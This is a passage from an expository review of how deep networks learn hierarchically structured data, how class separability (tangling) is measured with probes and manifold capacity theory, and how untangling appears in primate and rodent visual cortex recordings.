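The proof assumes that the designer knows the branching factor s and has built the network to match it, that no possible group is too rare, and that groups with different meanings have sufficiently different class probabilities. Ren and colleagues showed that random rules very probably meet the last requirement for one range of task sizes, provided the rules are constrained to keep the first symbol of each group evenly distributed. It remains open whether a similar proof works when the network has to discover the grouping. The proof also doesn't cover the joint training of all layers that Cagnetta and colleagues used in their main experiments.

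Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that deep networks need about m^L examples, while shallow ones need a number exponential in the length of the string. The 2026 proof establishes only that deep networks can succeed with few examples. The evidence that shallow networks must fail with so few is still experimental and heuristic.

### When the parts give no clue

Cagnetta and colleagues also built tasks that break the first condition by choosing the lists so that every group of symbols, at every level, is equally common in all classes. With two symbols, for example, X can stand for *aa* or *bb*, and Y for *ab* or *ba*. An *a* in the first position is then equally common in pairs that mean X and pairs that mean Y. Repeating this pattern at every level, with two classes, gives the parity function.

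These tasks have the same tree structure as before, and the networks had the right depth and filters. But their error stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly with more than two symbols. Small networks can represent parity, so the difficulty is in training them.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, explained why. In their version, the label is the parity of an unknown subset of d bits, so there are 2^d candidate functions. Any two of them agree on exactly half of the inputs, so a guess at the wrong subset gives no hint about the right one. Gradient descent adjusts the weights according to the slope of the error. The researchers proved that the slope varies very little between candidates: its variance is at most

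G²/2^d,

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For 30 bits the denominator is about a billion, so the slope is almost the same whichever subset is correct. The bound holds for every architecture, and adding layers does not change the denominator. In their experiment, a network wide enough to represent any of these functions made no progress beyond guessing at around 30 bits.

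The difficulty depends on not knowing which bits are in the subset. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. Their formal impossibility result also assumes a tiny error in the gradients the algorithm receives. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the result therefore does not rule out learning parity by stochastic gradient descent, which uses the gradients of individual examples. The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity function from those gradients.

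A slight correlation between individual input bits and the label can be enough to make the problem learnable. In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) trained a small network to find the parity of 5 relevant bits among 128. Training failed completely with fair bits, but the same network reached a perfect solution when each bit was 1 with probability 0.6. The bias correlates each relevant bit with the parity. In the two-bit case, for example, knowing one bit leaves the parity at 50–50 if the bits are fair but shifts the odds to 60–40 if they are biased.

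Malach and Shalev-Shwartz then studied trees of logic gates, each with two inputs. They proved that layer-by-layer gradient training learns such a tree efficiently, for many input distributions, if the output of every gate that affects the label correlates with the label. They also found that gradient-based training fails without such correlations. A network with one hidden layer and bounded weights would need exponentially many units for some of the learnable trees. These trees, unlike Telgarsky's tent map, have been proved both to require depth and to be learnable by a deep network.

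The same two researchers suggested in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019) that this limits the benefits of depth. They used classes with a fractal shape, which deep networks can represent with few units. If telling the classes apart depends mainly on the finest details, shallow networks cannot even approximate the answer, and they proved that gradient training of deep networks is then likely to fail too. They conjectured that this link between shallow approximation and deep training holds in general. The correlated hierarchy tasks fit the conjecture, because a single group of symbols already predicts the class slightly better than chance.

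Labels for the intermediate steps can replace the missing correlations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several small images in each input, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. When each input had enough images, networks trained only on the final answer made no visible progress, even after 20,000 steps. Networks also trained on the slope of each line learned much faster, in runs of 2,500 steps.

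### How closely images and text resemble the model

An image of a dog still shows a dog if it is slightly shifted or stretched, but the original model does not allow small shifts in its strings. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, allowed them by surrounding each informative symbol with s₀ blanks at every level. The symbol can occupy any of the s₀ + 1 positions without changing the label.

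The blanks make the task harder, by an amount that depends on the architecture. Convolutional networks needed about (s₀ + 1)² n_c m^L examples, while networks with separate weights for each position needed about (s₀ + 1)^L n_c m^L. Tomasini and Wyart could explain the factor (s₀ + 1)^L, since each weight receives mostly blanks, but not the square in the convolutional case.

In both kinds of network, insensitivity to shifts and insensitivity to synonyms appeared at the same training-set size, and the error fell at that point too. This happens because all shifted versions of all synonyms have the same correlation with the label, so a network groups them together. This could explain the earlier observation that networks that respond less to small smooth deformations make fewer errors on CIFAR-10. The model predicts that such networks are also insensitive to synonyms. Tomasini and Wyart could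 not test this on photographs because nobody had a procedure for swapping the synonymous parts of a real image.

Cagnetta and colleagues made a rougher comparison with CIFAR-10. With 10 classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, the law predicts that the task should take about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support, since the researchers chose plausible values instead of measuring them, and one more level would raise the estimate 5- to 15-fold. The failure of lazy training carries over only partly. Fixed convolutional kernels never solve the model's task, but on CIFAR-10 they came within a few percentage points of trained networks.

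Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, allow a more direct test. Researchers can add noise to a real image, let the network remove it, and see what has changed. The hierarchy model predicts that the class will change abruptly at a certain noise level, while some low-level features of the original survive. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) tested this on ImageNet, with averages over 100,000 samples, and found this pattern.

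*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) derives the further prediction that the blocks of symbols that change together are largest at an intermediate noise level, near the one at which the class changes. With little noise, only scattered symbols change. Near the intermediate level, a change high in the hierarchy replaces a whole block at once. With still more noise, the changes become less correlated again.

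In passages from Wikipedia, the correlated changes extended over 7 to 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) when the researchers masked about 60% of the text, and over shorter distances with more or less masking. ImageNet photographs showed a similar peak at 60% to 70% of the full noising process. Sclocchi and colleagues also analysed random fields with correlations between distant points but no hierarchy. In these fields, the blocks of correlated changes kept growing until the noise was complete, so correlations alone do not produce the peak.

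The comparison rules out one alternative but does not show that real data follow a tree of fixed rules. The image test also relied on a trained network, CLIP, to describe each patch, so the blocks partly reflect what CLIP treats as a unit. Sclocchi and colleagues note that real languages may require models in which rules depend on context. In the model, a group of symbols also has only one meaning, while a word such as "bank" or a dark patch in a photograph can have several. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) identifies this ambiguity as one of the complications that the model leaves out to remain tractable.

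## How tangling is measured

Cagnetta and colleagues wrote the rules of their task, so they could check whether a layer ignored synonyms. Nobody has such rules for photographs, speech or the firing of neurons, so researchers have to estimate from a limited set of examples how easily a hyperplane could separate the classes.

### Linear probes

The most direct method is to fit a linear readout and count its errors. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described linear probes for this purpose in 2016. The procedure has three steps:

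1. Freeze the network and record one layer's activations for a set of labelled inputs.
2. Fit a weight for each unit and a threshold on some of the inputs, usually with a penalty on large weights.
3. Measure the accuracy on the remaining, held-out inputs.

The third step is essential because, as with DiCarlo and Cox's images of two faces, a hyperplane can fit even random labels if the layer has at least as many units as there are training images.

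A probe's accuracy on held-out data is more informative than its training accuracy, but what it measures depends on how the data is split. If the training and test sets contain neighbouring frames of the same video, the probe can succeed by matching near-copies. Holding out whole views of an object tests tolerance to pose, and holding out whole objects tests whether a boundary for "dogs" also works for new dogs.

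A probe trained on few examples in many dimensions can miss a separating hyperplane that exists, so low accuracy doesn't prove that the classes are tangled. Two layers may also both reach 100% accuracy even though the classes nearly touch in one and lie far apart in the other. Separation is easier in layers with more units because they have more dimensions. A fairer comparison would measure how much a layer can separate per neuron.

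### How many points a hyperplane can sort

Cover's theorem gives the answer for single points. Suppose P points in N dimensions avoid special alignments, and the readout has its threshold fixed at zero. Of the 2^P ways to label the points yes or no, a hyperplane can produce

2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)].

For four points in a plane, the count is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. In general, the share of linearly separable labellings equals the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For P = 2N, that chance is one half.

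With 100 neurons, every labelling of 100 points works. The share of labellings that work is still 93% for 180 points, but it falls to 50% for 200, 9% for 220 and less than 0.1% for 250. The drop becomes sharper as the number of neurons, N, grows. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (Chung, 2017) defines Cover's capacity as the number of points per neuron at which half the labellings work. This capacity is 2, so N neurons can sort about 2N random points.

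### Replacing points with manifolds

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extended this theory from points to whole manifolds. Each of P manifolds gets a random label, and the readout must give that label to every point on the manifold. Manifold capacity, written α, is the largest ratio P/N at which a hyperplane that does this almost certainly exists when P and N are large.

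Capacity lies between two extremes. If the manifolds shrink to points, the capacity is 2. If they are infinite D-dimensional flat spaces, the readout's weights must be orthogonal to every direction within them, or the weighted sum would eventually change sign. This uses up PD dimensions and leaves N − PD in which to separate the P centres. The centres are points, so at capacity P = 2(N − PD), which gives P/N = 2/(1 + 2D), or 2/3 for infinite lines.

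Finite manifolds fall in between. For line segments, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, found that

1/α = ½ + (2/π) arctan R,

where R is half the segment's length, measured in units of its centre's typical distance from the origin. For R = 1 the capacity is 1. Only the two ends of a segment matter to a hyperplane, and at this length they behave like two independent random points, so the capacity is half that of single points.

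### Radius and dimension

The formula for D-dimensional balls of radius R works in a similar way. Draw a random number t₀ from the standard normal distribution, and let t be the length of a vector of D more such numbers. These numbers represent the effect of all the other manifolds on the readout, along the direction of the ball's centre and within the ball's own D directions. If the readout only has to classify correctly, with no safety margin, 1/α is the average of F, where

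- F = 0 if t₀ ≥ Rt. The ball is already on the correct side.
- F = (Rt − t₀)²/(1 + R²) if −t/R < t₀ < Rt. The hyperplane touches the ball at one point.
- F = t₀² + t² if t₀ ≤ −t/R. The hyperplane contains the entire ball.

The table shows how many balls a layer of 1,000 neurons can sort, according to this formula. For comparison, the same layer can sort 2,000 points.

| Dimension of each ball | R = 0.1 | R = 0.5 | R = 1 | Unlimited R |
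|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,775 | 1,258 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 10 | 1,262 | 360 | 182 | 95 |
| 100 | 525 | 48 | 20 | 10 |

Radius affects capacity more in high dimensions. Increasing the radius R from 0.1 to 1 reduces capacity by less than half for line segments but by 96% for 100-dimensional balls. When the dimension D is high, separating small balls is like separating their centres with a margin of R√D, which is already 1 for R = 0.1 and D = 100.

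Different shapes can also have nearly the same capacity. In the table, the capacities for segments with R = 0.5 and ten-dimensional balls with R = 0.1 differ by only four manifolds. Chung and Abbott (2021) point out this trade-off between radius and dimension in *Neural population geometry*. Because of it, a change in capacity does not show which property of the manifolds changed.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) gives a shorter formula for high-dimensional manifolds, α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D. It works well when R√D is much larger than 1. With D = 100, it gives 50 balls instead of 48 for R = 0.5, but 1,010 instead of 525 for R = 0.1.

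### Anchor points and correlated centres

Real manifolds are not balls, so Chung and colleagues had to define radius and dimension for any shape. They started from the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of points, with at most one from each manifold or from the smallest convex shape around it. Each of these points is called its manifold's anchor point. Replacing every manifold with its anchor point would leave the hyperplane unchanged.

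A manifold's anchor point moves when the other manifolds change position or label. The manifold radius R_M is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor point from the manifold's centre, again relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The manifold dimension is

D_M = average of (t · ŝ)²,

where t is now the random vector itself, rather than its length, and ŝ is the direction from the centre to the anchor point. For a ball, ŝ always points directly opposite to t, so D_M equals D. For other shapes it can be much smaller. Chung and colleagues found that a ball with radius R_M and dimension D_M has nearly the same capacity as the original manifold once D_M is about 5 or more.

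A manifold's dimension, D_M, also depends on its size. For example, an ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long has a D_M of about 14 when it is small, because only the long axes matter much. When it is very large, the hyperplane must avoid the short axes too, and D_M approaches 200. A change in manifold dimension between two layers may therefore come partly from a change in radius.

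The basic theory assumes that the manifolds have random, unrelated positions and orientations. Manifolds can be harder to separate if their centres are correlated, meaning they crowd in the same directions. Li and colleagues report that the centres of real object manifolds are substantially correlated, mostly along a few directions. They remove those directions before computing the capacity, so the result describes the remaining data rather than the original layer.

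Shared directions of variation can instead let a readout sort more manifolds. In the table, a readout of 1,000 neurons can sort only 95 unlimited ten-dimensional manifolds. If all the manifolds varied along the same ten directions, the readout would lose only those ten dimensions and could sort 2 × 990 = 1,980 manifolds.

### GLUE: using the actual arrangement

A data set contains one particular arrangement of classes, not random draws from an infinite supply. *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework called GLUE for such data. Its central quantity is the critical number of neurons, N_crit. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) defines N_crit as the smallest n for which the manifolds remain separable at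 least half the time when the data are projected onto n random directions. The capacity is P/N_crit.

A calculation with random vectors avoids having to try every n. For a given labelling and a readout with zero threshold, it works as follows:

1. Reverse the sign of every point with the label "no". A readout that separates the classes now gives every point a positive sum.
2. Form all weighted sums of these points with weights of zero or more. They make up a cone that starts at the origin.
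3. Draw a random vector with N independent normal entries and find the nearest point in the cone.
4. Record that point's squared distance from the origin. The average over many random vectors is N_crit.

For ten points at right angles to each other, the capacity matches Cover's theorem. The point in their cone nearest to the random vector keeps the vector's positive coordinates along those ten directions and replaces the negative ones with 0. Its squared length averages 5, so N_crit is 5 and the capacity is 10/5 = 2. For larger data sets, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes an estimate based on quadratic programming, a standard optimisation method.

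GLUE also breaks N_crit down into an effective dimension, an effective radius and a third factor called utility, Ψ, which lies between 0 and 1:

N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)).

N_crit can distinguish two layers on which a probe scores 100%, because it measures how well the classes stay separated when most directions are removed. But it can also make useful information look hard to reach. Suppose one neuron in 1,000 signals the class perfectly and the others vary widely for unrelated reasons. A probe can use that neuron alone, but a random projection mixes it with the others, so N_crit is high.

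### Other readouts

Linear capacity is a poor measure of tangling when classes are very tangled. If M images of one class are no more alike than M unrelated random points, the capacity is about 2/M, or 0.04 for 50 images. In *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information*, Mignacco, Chou and Chung (2024) note that linear capacity stays near its lower limit in the early layers of deep networks, so it does not reflect changes from one layer to the next there.

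They therefore used a more powerful readout. K fixed hyperplanes through the origin divide the space into as many as 2^K regions, each with its own linear readout. If the hyperplanes are at right angles, each region receives about 1/2^K of the random points, and its readout can sort 2N of them. The capacity is then 2^(K+1), or 16 for three hyperplanes, but it is lower when the hyperplanes point in similar directions. A larger K can detect separation that a single hyperplane misses, but the readout also does more of the separating, so results with different values of K aren't comparable.

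In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) extended capacity to continuous quantities such as position and size. They divide the quantity's range into P bins and treat the responses in each bin as one manifold. The readout's weighted sum must come within a tolerance ε of the correct value for every response. For random points and zero tolerance, the capacity is 1, because N weights can satisfy N equations. This version can show whether a layer has kept information such as pose or collapsed it.

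### Intrinsic dimension, participation ratio and curvature

Other measures describe the shape of a manifold without asking what a readout can do with it. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on the manifold. The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates it from r₁ and r₂, the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly at this scale, r₂ is more than twice r₁ with probability 1/2^d. That is a quarter of the time on a surface and once in 1,024 times in ten dimensions. The estimate is

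d = 1 / average of ln(r₂/r₁).

When there are few points in many dimensions, neighbours are far apart and the estimate is usually too low. Noise can raise the estimate, because very close neighbours may differ mainly by noise.

The participation ratio counts the straight axes that a cloud of points occupies. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the cloud's principal axes:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

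The participation ratio is 10 for ten equal variances and close to 1 when a single variance dominates. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 2, because it spans a plane.

The measures can differ widely for a more complicated closed curve. Chung and colleagues studied curves made of sine and cosine waves of equal amplitude. With ten frequencies, such a curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 20. Its manifold dimension D_M is about 6 when the curve is small and rises towards 20 as the curve grows.

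Curvature measures how sharply a path turns. Researchers can measure it for a video by drawing an arrow from each frame's representation to the next and computing the angle between neighbouring arrows. A straight path gives 0 degrees. The angle depends on the spacing of the frames, since points 10 degrees apart on a circle give a turn of 10 degrees, while points 90 degrees apart give 90.

Dimension, participation ratio and curvature each describe one manifold at a time, so none of them has to change when classes become separable. Sliding the disc out of the ring separates the two classes without changing any of these measures for either class. Bending the plane into a bowl also separates them, but it increases the disc's curvature. Dimension can also rise with separability, as *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* reports for visual area V2 in macaques. Straight paths can still be tangled.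 If three parallel segments lie side by side in a plane, no line can separate the middle one from the outer two.

### Labels, samples and inputs

Capacity theory usually assigns labels at random, so one task might group dogs with teapots and the next dogs with ships. A real task may be much easier than the average random one. Chung and colleagues also analysed the case of recognising one object among many, where only a few labels are "yes". If 1% of random points have the label "yes" and the readout has an adjustable threshold, their formula gives a capacity of about 19 instead of 2. Very large manifolds lose this advantage because the readout still has to avoid their directions of variation.

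Real tasks can also depend on the same underlying variables. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) develops a separate theory for sets of such tasks and identifies four statistics of neural activity that determine how well a linear readout generalises on them.

A sampled manifold is also easier to separate than the complete one. Adding images of a class can enlarge the cone in the GLUE calculation but never shrink it, so N_crit can only stay the same or rise. Comparisons between layers or animals therefore need the same number of samples per class. Capacity does not directly predict accuracy on new images, since the theory covers only whether a hyperplane can separate the sampled points. Li and colleagues suggest the width of the gap around the hyperplane as a better predictor.

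The choice of inputs affects every measure. Faces photographed from nearly the same angle form small manifolds, and a wider range of poses makes them larger. A small radius may therefore mean either that the representation is tolerant of variation or that the pictures vary little.

The best geometry also depends on the task. A high manifold dimension reduces capacity, but Li and colleagues found that high-dimensional manifolds help a simple readout learn new categories from a few examples. That readout averages the examples of each category and assigns a new image to the nearest average. When variation within a category is spread over many dimensions, less of it lies along the line between two averages, so it causes fewer errors.

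### Separation that the network may not use

Measures of separability show what a readout could extract from a layer, which may differ from what the network uses. For example, a unit could perfectly signal the direction of the light in a photograph but have outgoing weights of zero. A probe on its layer could then read the direction without error, even though the unit has no effect on the network's output. A network can also use information that a linear probe misses, because later layers can combine units non-linearly.

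Even the last layer's readout can fail to use the separation available to it. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) compared networks' own readouts with probes trained on the same examples. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but succeeds on new examples only much later. One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. During the delay, the representation gradually improved, while the network's own readout remained biased towards the training examples.

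A gap between the probe's accuracy and the network's shows that the readout is missing information, but equal accuracy doesn't show that the probe and the network use the same directions in the representation. To test whether a network relies on a particular separation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

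## Recordings from animal and human brains

Researchers can fit a linear probe to recordings from a brain, much as they fit one to a network layer. They show an animal many images, record how strongly a sample of neurons responds to each, and look for a weighted sum of the responses that identifies the object. Most of these experiments use rhesus macaques. Kar and DiCarlo (2024) explain in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition in Primates* that macaques recognise objects about as well as people do, have corresponding brain areas, and allow far more precise recordings than are possible in humans. The evidence about people therefore comes mainly from comparing their behaviour with the activity of monkey neurons.

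### Reading objects from IT

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, recorded from IT in two macaques whose only task was to keep their eyes on a central point. Each site usually recorded several neighbouring neurons. The animals saw 77 grey-scale objects from eight categories, including human faces, vehicles and food, each for 93 milliseconds. The researchers counted the spikes between 100 and 300 milliseconds after each image appeared, then trained linear classifiers on the counts from some presentations and tested them on others.

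| Recording sites | Category (chance 12.5%) | Identity (chance 1.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 49% |
| 256 | 94% | 72% |

These accuracies alone are weak evidence of untangling. Every test image had also appeared in training, so the readout could succeed even if the full object manifolds were tangled. A better test used 71 other sites and showed each object in five versions: at the standard size in the centre, at half and double that size, and shifted sideways by 2 or 4 degrees of visual angle. A classifier trained on one version had to categorise the objects in the other four. With 64 sites, its performance fell by less than 10%, so hyperplanes fitted to one size and position also worked for the others. (DiCarlo and Cox later gave the size of the population as about 200 neurons.)

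Classifiers with curved boundaries did no better than linear ones on IT. DiCarlo and Cox add that the same classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size, so the classifier alone could not explain the result. But the simulation was a weak comparison. A V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the image, so when an object moves by 4 degrees, it activates neurons for which the classifier has learned no useful weights. The images also differed in brightness and contrast, which were partial cues to the category.

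Hung and colleagues also checked whether tolerance requires practice with a particular object. The monkeys had seen each familiar object about 30,000 times at the standard size and position. At 13 sites, the researchers compared familiar objects with ones the monkeys had never seen, and found no significant difference in how well the neurons kept their preferences across sizes and positions. The tolerance must therefore come from features that many objects share, from inborn wiring, or from both.

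### Real V4 instead of simulated V1

In *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, Rust and DiCarlo (2010) compared recordings from IT and V4, the area just before IT. Neural populations in both areas distinguished natural images about equally well, but IT distinguished objects better when their position, size or background changed. A general loss of visual detail in V4 can't easily explain this difference, given how well V4 distinguished the original images. The result fits the idea that IT reformats information that is already present.

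IT was also much more sensitive to scrambling, which keeps an image's local statistics but destroys the arrangement of its features. AND-like units should produce this sensitivity, and OR-like units should produce the greater tolerance. The two properties can increase together in single neurons. According to *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* (2016), the IT neurons most selective for shape also kept their preferences best across changes in size, position and orientation.

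### Predicting what people find difficult

The objects that are hardest for an accurate readout to classify might not be the ones that are hardest for people. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) compared readouts with people in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*. They made 5,760 images by placing 64 computer-generated objects on unrelated natural backgrounds and varying the objects' position, size and pose. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques, and tested 104 people on images from the same set.

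People took 64 tests, ranging from telling cars from other things to telling one face from seven others. Majaj and colleagues scored each test with

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate),

where Z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and 2 corresponds to 84% correct when the answers have no bias. They computed the same 64 scores for each neural readout and measured how closely its ranking of the tests matched the human one. For comparison, a typical person's scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of the whole group.

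Linear readouts of about 100 or more IT sites matched the human pattern as well as an individual person did. Readouts of V4, simulated V1, pixels and the computer-vision features of the time did not. Changing the decoder type or adding neurons didn't bring V4 or simulated V1 up to that level.

V4 neurons respond to smaller parts of the image than IT neurons do, so changes in the objects' position might have put V4 at a disadvantage. Majaj and colleagues therefore ran 32 tests with every object in the centre, using 58 sites from each area. The correlation with human scores was 0.87 for IT and −0.20 for V4, compared with 0.89 between people. V4 outperformed people on 12 of these tests, mostly ones that required identifying an object in a fixed view. V4 carried plenty of information, but the tests that were difficult for a linear readout of it were different from those that were difficult for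 people.

A rank correlation does not depend on the overall level of performance. Majaj and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy, as well as its pattern across tests, would take about 60,000 IT neurons. Their main analysis averaged each neural response over typically about 50 presentations, whereas a person sees an image once. They also assumed that monkeys and people find the same tests difficult. The match shows that a linear readout of IT can explain the pattern of human performance, but the brain could use a different readout.

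### Flattened or collapsed?

Both flattening and collapse made faces separable in DiCarlo and Cox's simulations, but complete collapse would erase an object's position and size. Hung and colleagues could read position and size from the same sites that signalled category, although they tested only three positions and three sizes. A site's ability to signal position or size had little relation to its ability to signal category.

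In 2016, DiCarlo's laboratory ran a stronger test on the set of 5,760 images, using linear readouts to estimate each object's position, size and pose as well as its category. Readouts from IT performed better than those from V4 and a model of V1 on all these properties, including position, which textbooks usually associate with early areas. The IT readouts also best matched the pattern of human performance. Position, size and pose therefore became easier to read out along with identity, so IT does not completely collapse this variation.

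A manifold can be curved even when pose can be read out linearly. For example, the points (t, t²) form a parabola, but their first coordinate is t. A linear readout needs only one direction that tracks pose, and the manifold can bend in every other direction.

The variation can also remain without interfering with identity if the two lie in different directions. A code is factorised if changing one property, such as pose, moves the population's response along directions that barely overlap with those for another property, such as identity. In macaques, pose and background become more factorised from identity between V4 and IT, which accounts for much of the improvement in reading identity. Factorisation can also separate simpler properties before IT. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (2025) finds that natural texture usually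 increases a V4 neuron's response, but a change in contrast can cancel the increase, so a single response is ambiguous. A linear decoder could still reliably tell low-contrast texture from high-contrast noise after the direction that tracked contrast was removed.

DiCarlo and Cox also imagined manifolds lined up so that the same change in pose has a similar effect on the representation of every object. Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, tested a related but stricter property called equivariance, in which rotating an object always applies the corresponding rotation to its representation. They showed one monkey 20 objects from 50 viewpoints spread over a sphere and analysed the responses of 29 IT neurons. For each object, they searched for the three-dimensional projection of the responses in which equivariance held best.

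The rule held better than it did with shuffled viewpoints, but no better than it did in the image pixels. Category and identity were easy to read from the same recordings. With 29 neurons from one animal, the experiment could easily have missed a better projection, and a readout can recover pose without exact equivariance. Still, the evidence for orderly, aligned manifolds is much weaker than the evidence against complete collapse. IT keeps the variation and separates much of it from identity, but nobody has shown that it flattens the manifolds.

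### Rats and mice

Rodent studies recorded V1 directly instead of simulating it. In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, Tafazoli and colleagues recorded 771 units, which were single neurons or small clusters, from V1 and three neighbouring areas (LM, LI and LL) in 26 anaesthetised rats. The rats saw a total of 380 views of ten objects, which varied in properties such as position and size.

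In V1, a unit's response often depended mainly on how much light the object cast on its receptive field, the part of the scene to which it responds. This dependence became much weaker from V1 to LL, while single units and populations became substantially better at distinguishing objects across views. Neurons in V1 and LL responded to a similar proportion of the images, as expected if selectivity and tolerance increased together. An increase in selectivity alone would have lowered that proportion. The rats were under anaesthesia, so these changes across areas did not depend on attention or on performing a task.

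Froudarakis, Cohen and colleagues (2020) recorded thousands of neurons at once in mice for *Object manifold geometry across the mouse cortical visual hierarchy*. Areas LM, LI and AL carried more linearly decodable information about objects than the other visual areas. They also had higher manifold capacity, and their object manifolds had smaller radii and fewer dimensions. These changes are in the direction of collapse, but a manifold can shrink considerably and still preserve information about the object's position or size. A smaller relative radius can also mean that the manifolds have moved further from the origin without shrinking.

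The rodent results make it less likely that untangling is unique to primates or to simulated V1. They don't show that the mouse and rat areas correspond to V4 and IT or perform the same steps. Ten objects are also far fewer than the tens of thousands people can recognise.

### A parity problem in V2

Objects vary in so many ways that it is hard to say exactly which non-linear step separates them. Ma and colleagues used a much simpler problem in *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* (2025), reanalysing recordings of 93 neurons in area V2 of two macaques. The monkeys had watched moving dots that created the illusion of a tilted edge, and reported whether it leaned left or right.

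Each motion stimulus had three binary features, so the eight stimuli formed the corners of a cube. The dots moved along a horizontal or vertical axis, outwards or inwards, and in a clockwise-like or anticlockwise-like arrangement. Changing any one feature reversed the tilt. The task is therefore three-bit parity, and no plane can separate the corners with one tilt from those with the other.

Multiplying the features together makes left and right tilts linearly separable. Two features x and z, each equal to 1 or −1, give the four corners of a square, and no line can separate one diagonal pair of corners from the other. Adding the coordinate v = xz raises the pair (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to height 1 and lowers the other pair to −1, so the plane v = 0 separates them. Ma and colleagues call this operation a twist because it turns two parallel edges of the square in opposite directions. A second twist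 multiplies v by the remaining feature y, giving xyz, which has one sign for a left tilt and the other for a right tilt.

The researchers looked for all of these products in the V2 recordings. They found seven directions at right angles to each other, and a linear classifier could read each one. The directions did not all become readable at the same time:

| What the direction signals | Number of directions | Average time after the stimulus appeared |
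|---|---|---|
| One motion feature | 3 | 51 ms |
| Product of two features | 3 | 65 ms |
| Product of all three (the tilt) | 1 | 87 ms |

The order fits a process in which V2 combines two features and then adds the third. However, the products might carry weaker signals, which would take longer to rise above the noise even if all the directions formed at the same time. V2 could also inherit some of them from V1 or receive them as feedback from later areas.

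Each of eight stimuli can take one of two labels, giving 2⁸ = 256 possible tasks. By Cover's theorem, if the eight points span seven dimensions, a hyperplane can solve any of these tasks. Responses from more than 81 of the V2 neurons were enough to solve all 256 with at least 75% accuracy. When Ma and colleagues replaced these neurons with artificial ones that each responded to only one feature, the number of solvable tasks levelled off at 104, the number a plane can solve on the original cube. The extra dimensions therefore came from neurons that combined features non-linearly.

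The experiment shows that V2 responds differently to each of the eight patterns, but eight is too few to show that the tilt readout would work for new ones.

Dimensionality increased in V2 but decreased in the object manifolds of the mouse areas. These results are compatible because Ma and colleagues counted the dimensions spanned by the average responses to eight stimuli from both classes, whereas Froudarakis and colleagues measured the variation within each object's manifold. Classes can become easier to separate when they spread over more dimensions or when the variation within each class shrinks.

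### Swapping an object during an eye movement

Images seen in quick succession usually show the same object. DiCarlo's laboratory tested whether the visual system learns tolerance from this regularity by disrupting it. An object appeared to one side of a monkey's gaze, and while the monkey moved its eyes towards it, the experimenters replaced it with a different object. If the brain links images that follow each other closely, it should start to treat the first object at that position and the second object at the centre of gaze as the same object.

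As predicted, IT neurons that had preferred one object to another gradually lost this preference at the position where the objects were swapped, but kept it at a comparison position where the objects did not change. The effect appeared within a couple of hours and needed no labels or rewards for telling the objects apart. Similar swaps also made people more likely to confuse the objects.

In *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) connected the changes in neurons to those in behaviour. They combined a model of how single IT neurons change with experience with a linear readout like the one Majaj and colleagues had tested. Once fitted to monkey recordings, the model largely predicted the direction, size and time course of the changes in human performance.

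These experiments test the cause of tolerance, so they provide stronger evidence for a mechanism than recordings of untangled responses do. They show that timing can alter tolerance in an adult brain, but not that timing produced it originally. The neurons in Hung and colleagues' experiment already tolerated changes in objects that the monkeys had never seen.

### Images that take longer

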